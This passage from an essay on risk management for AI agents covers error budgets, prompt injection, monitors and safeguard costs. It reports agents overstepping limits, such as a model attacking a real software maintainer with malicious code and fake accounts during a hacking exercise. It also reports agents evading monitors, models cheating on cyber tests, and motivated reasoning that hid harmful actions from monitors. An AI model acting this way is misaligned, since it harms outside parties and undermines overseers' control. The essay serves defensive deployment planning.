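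A team can still estimate how much its list leaves out. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next error is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of errors. Suppose the database agent's 60 harmful actions in a year fall into 12 kinds, six of which have occurred only once. Then about 6/60, or 10 percent, of its future harmful actions would be of a new kind, or about one every two months. If no safeguard worked against them, the company would suffer a severe loss every two months instead of every 24. The estimate assumes that the agent and its work stay the same, and it depends on how finely the team sorts the errors.

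Broad limits, such as a backup that the agent can't reach, work without a list of known errors. In this example, they would have to prevent or repair about 92 percent of the new kinds of harm, and the remaining 8 percent or so would still use up the whole error budget.

But a limit restricts only the quantity it measures. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates to avoid restarts. That costs nothing and changes one setting, so neither a spending cap nor a cap on records would stop it. Narrower permissions would, unless the agent needs control of the updates to do its job.

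The owner should therefore list the worst outcomes that the agent's permissions allow, without guessing how likely they are. If one of them is unacceptable and the agent can't do the task with less access, the owner should not give it the task.

### Attackers look for the misses

An average miss rate predicts harm only if the cases that reach the gate are independent of its weaknesses. Suppose 1 percent of possible attacks would get past a gate. Someone who tries 300 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly.

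For agents, the main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is so hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by marking which part of a request is data, because the database will then never treat that part as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next. Training can make it less likely to follow planted instructions, but there may never be a complete fix.

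In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 attack attempts had succeeded against any of three models in auto mode. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks that succeeded in ten of 15 runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's applies only to attacks like those in its test. The 720 attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so if repeats of a scenario always end the same way, the result supports only a success rate below about 4 percent for such attacks. Anthropic replied to Rehberger that auto mode is a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access.

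Tests of monitors have the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

David C recommends fixed rules outside the model and passes on the principle that when a model processes text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then not open customer records. The software developer Simon Willison also wants agents to run without access to data or tools that an attacker could use to do harm. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. That helps, but the classifier still has to recognise the action, whereas a network rule that permits only listed destinations works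 without recognising it.

The system's owner should plan as though an attacker controlled every tool the agent can use. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

### A model that works against its limits

An agent can also do harm because it helps the agent finish its task. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts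 to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier work that the model carried forward, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four clarifications, when asked separately, the model usually answered that an attack would do real harm and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

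Information works better against ordinary errors. In the earlier tests of permission gates, one sentence stating the limits stopped the agents from attempting any forbidden action. The comparison isn't exact, because an instruction in the user's own request might influence an agent more than a line in a summary. A team that tested Mythos 5 only by asking what it thought of the attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

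The model's mistakes were also all biased toward one conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported that conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a planted target. Voting among several runs would not remove such a bias. The researchers call the bias motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, not some separate aim. In a review of other incidents, Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

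This weakens any monitor that relies on the agent's own account. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, unusual data leaving the institute's research systems alerted its security team. That evidence did not depend on what the model wrote about itself.

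An agent with a goal can also keep trying to get around a monitor that blocks it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each require an operation a monitor forbids. Agents had three attempts at each task. Without being told to, they tried to evade the monitor in up to 98 percent of tasks and succeeded in up to 88 percent.

Physical and technical barriers still help. Järviniemi and colleagues ran several models through 100 other simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or out of scope. Two models can therefore have equally low attack rates in a well-defended test but behave very differently where defences are weaker. All of this evidence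 comes from cybersecurity exercises, and much of it from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour.

If an agent tries to get round a control, it is safer for the owner to withdraw the permission involved until the developer has changed the model and new tests support restoring it. The owner should not count the attempt against the error budget, because the budget assumes a stable error rate. UK AISI now holds that its test environments must prevent harm even if a model behaves unexpectedly. An owner can apply the same standard to any permission that could cause a severe loss.

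### Harm that nobody notices and nobody can undo

An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong person may trigger no error message or complaint. Slightly wrong tax advice can look just like good advice, and the customer who overpays may never find out. An undo window is useless if no one notices the error. Only checks made before the file or advice goes out can prevent the harm, so any error they miss causes a loss.

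Even a developer with complete records can overlook such an event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that contained this incident, and did not find it until August. The Australian Signals Directorate says that logs can look legitimate when an attacker works through a trusted agent, which delays detection.

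Unnoticed harm also makes the measured rate of harm too low. If people notice one wrong disclosure in ten, two reports a year imply about 20 wrong disclosures, and a year without reports is weak evidence that there were none. The owner therefore needs experts to audit a random sample of answers. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful requires reviewing about 3,000 answers and finding no harmful ones. At 20 minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. A limit of one in 100,000 would take 100,000 hours. Both figures assume that the experts recognise every harmful answer.

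Changing the task is usually cheaper. An agent that never receives confidential records can't disclose them. An agent that gives advice can be limited to questions whose answers software can verify, or to preparing drafts for a qualified person who works out the answer independently. If neither is possible, and the owner can't afford an audit large enough to show that the agent's error rate is tolerable, the agent should not give the advice.

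### Another safeguard or a better model?

An extra check saves money only on errors that get past the existing safeguards. A better model also saves the cost of dealing with errors that the safeguards catch. Suppose an agent makes e harmful errors a month and the safeguards miss a share m of them. Each missed error costs L, and each caught error costs h in staff time. The total monthly cost is:

e[mL + (1 − m)h]

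Another check that catches a fraction c of the missed errors saves e × m × c × (L − h). A model that reduces errors by a fraction d saves d times the total cost above. The owner then subtracts each option's running cost, including the cost of the new check's false blocks.

The table assumes 1,000 errors a month, a loss of $10,000 for each missed error and $50 for each caught one.

| Share that existing safeguards miss | Saved by a check that catches half of those | Saved by a model with 10% fewer errors | Fall in errors that would match the check |
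|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $497,500 | $104,500 | 48% |
| 1% | $49,750 | $14,950 | 33% |
| 0.1% | $4,975 | $5,995 | 8% |

When safeguards are weak, adding another check is much better than switching to a more accurate model. When they already catch 99.9 percent of errors, a model that makes 10 percent fewer errors saves more money than a check that halves the number that get through. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a month and the new check wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones at $2 each, those blocks cost about $2,000 a month. The more accurate model remains the better choice unless it costs over $3,000 a month more than the old one.

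The calculation assumes that the better model's remaining errors are as easy to catch as the old model's, and the team has to test that assumption. It also applies only to losses that the owner can fairly express in money, not to deaths.

### Do better models make the safeguards unnecessary?

Some recent results favour improving the model over improving the system around it. In the 72-scenario test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with no gate and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time with no gate, so the choice of model mattered far more than the gate. Anthropic had an interest in that comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. But the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, which should if anything have made the test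 harder for Anthropic. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks was 60 percent for Mythos 5 and zero for the later Claude Opus 5.5.

Safeguards also cost about the same however rarely the model errs, so with a sufficiently reliable model they cost more than they save. In the earlier example, auto mode's false blocks cost $80 a month. If each harmful action costs $2,000 and auto mode catches 83 percent of them, it pays for itself only if the agent attempts at least one about every 21 months.

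The main reply is that owners give more capable agents larger tasks. Anthropic says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours. If a new model makes a tenth as many harmful errors per action but takes ten times as many actions, the number of harmful errors stays the same. If it also gains access to systems where an error does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is ten times as high.

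Greater capability does not always bring better behaviour either. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The rates may have risen because more capable models overcame obstacles that stopped their predecessors. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, since in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. The improvement in later Claude models is also uncertain, because they recognised much more often that they were being tested. Separately, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat on some cyber tests, with no clear trend as capability rose, and suggested that training methods mattered more.

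If an owner keeps the task the same and the measured error rate falls, it is reasonable to remove checks that no longer catch enough errors to justify the effort. Limits on the worst case, such as narrow credentials and separate backups, are still worth keeping. They add little work while nothing goes wrong, and they protect against attacks and unknown errors, for which no measured rate is reliable.

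### Choosing what to do

The owner can work through these steps in order:

1. List the worst outcomes that the agent's permissions allow, assuming that an attacker or the agent itself tries to cause them. If the people who would suffer one of them could not accept it, narrow the task. If the agent can't do the task with less access, withhold it.
2. If serious harm could go unnoticed, and no affordable audit could show that it is rare enough, narrow or withhold the task in the same way.
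3. Compare a cautious estimate of the remaining harm with the error budget. If the harm is within the budget, deploy the agent and continue monitoring it.
4. If the harm exceeds the budget, check whether a few kinds of action or a few conditions cause most of it. If so, remove those from the task and repeat step 3.
5. Otherwise, find the cheapest combination of safeguards and improvements to the component that should bring the harm within the budget. Test it before deployment. If there is none, withhold the task.

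The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That is a sensible default for an organisation that has not measured its agent's errors. Their guidance also suggests considering whether a repetitive process is worth doing at all. If it is, the owner should check that people or other software would do less harm before ruling out an agent.

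In the database example, an attacker who took control of the agent could send out every confidential record the agent can read. The owner decides at step 1 that this is unacceptable and removes the agent's ability to send outside messages. The gate still lets through 0.765 harmful reversible actions a month. If drills show that the company repairs only 90 percent of those in time, it will suffer a severe loss about every 13 months, not every 24. If the losses don't come from a single kind of action, the company has to raise its repair rate to the 94.6 percent calculated earlier, find a model that makes about 46 percent fewer harmful errors, or combine smaller improvements in both. If the best available model makes only 30 percent fewer and the company can't improve its repairs or add another effective check, it should limit the agent to reading the database.
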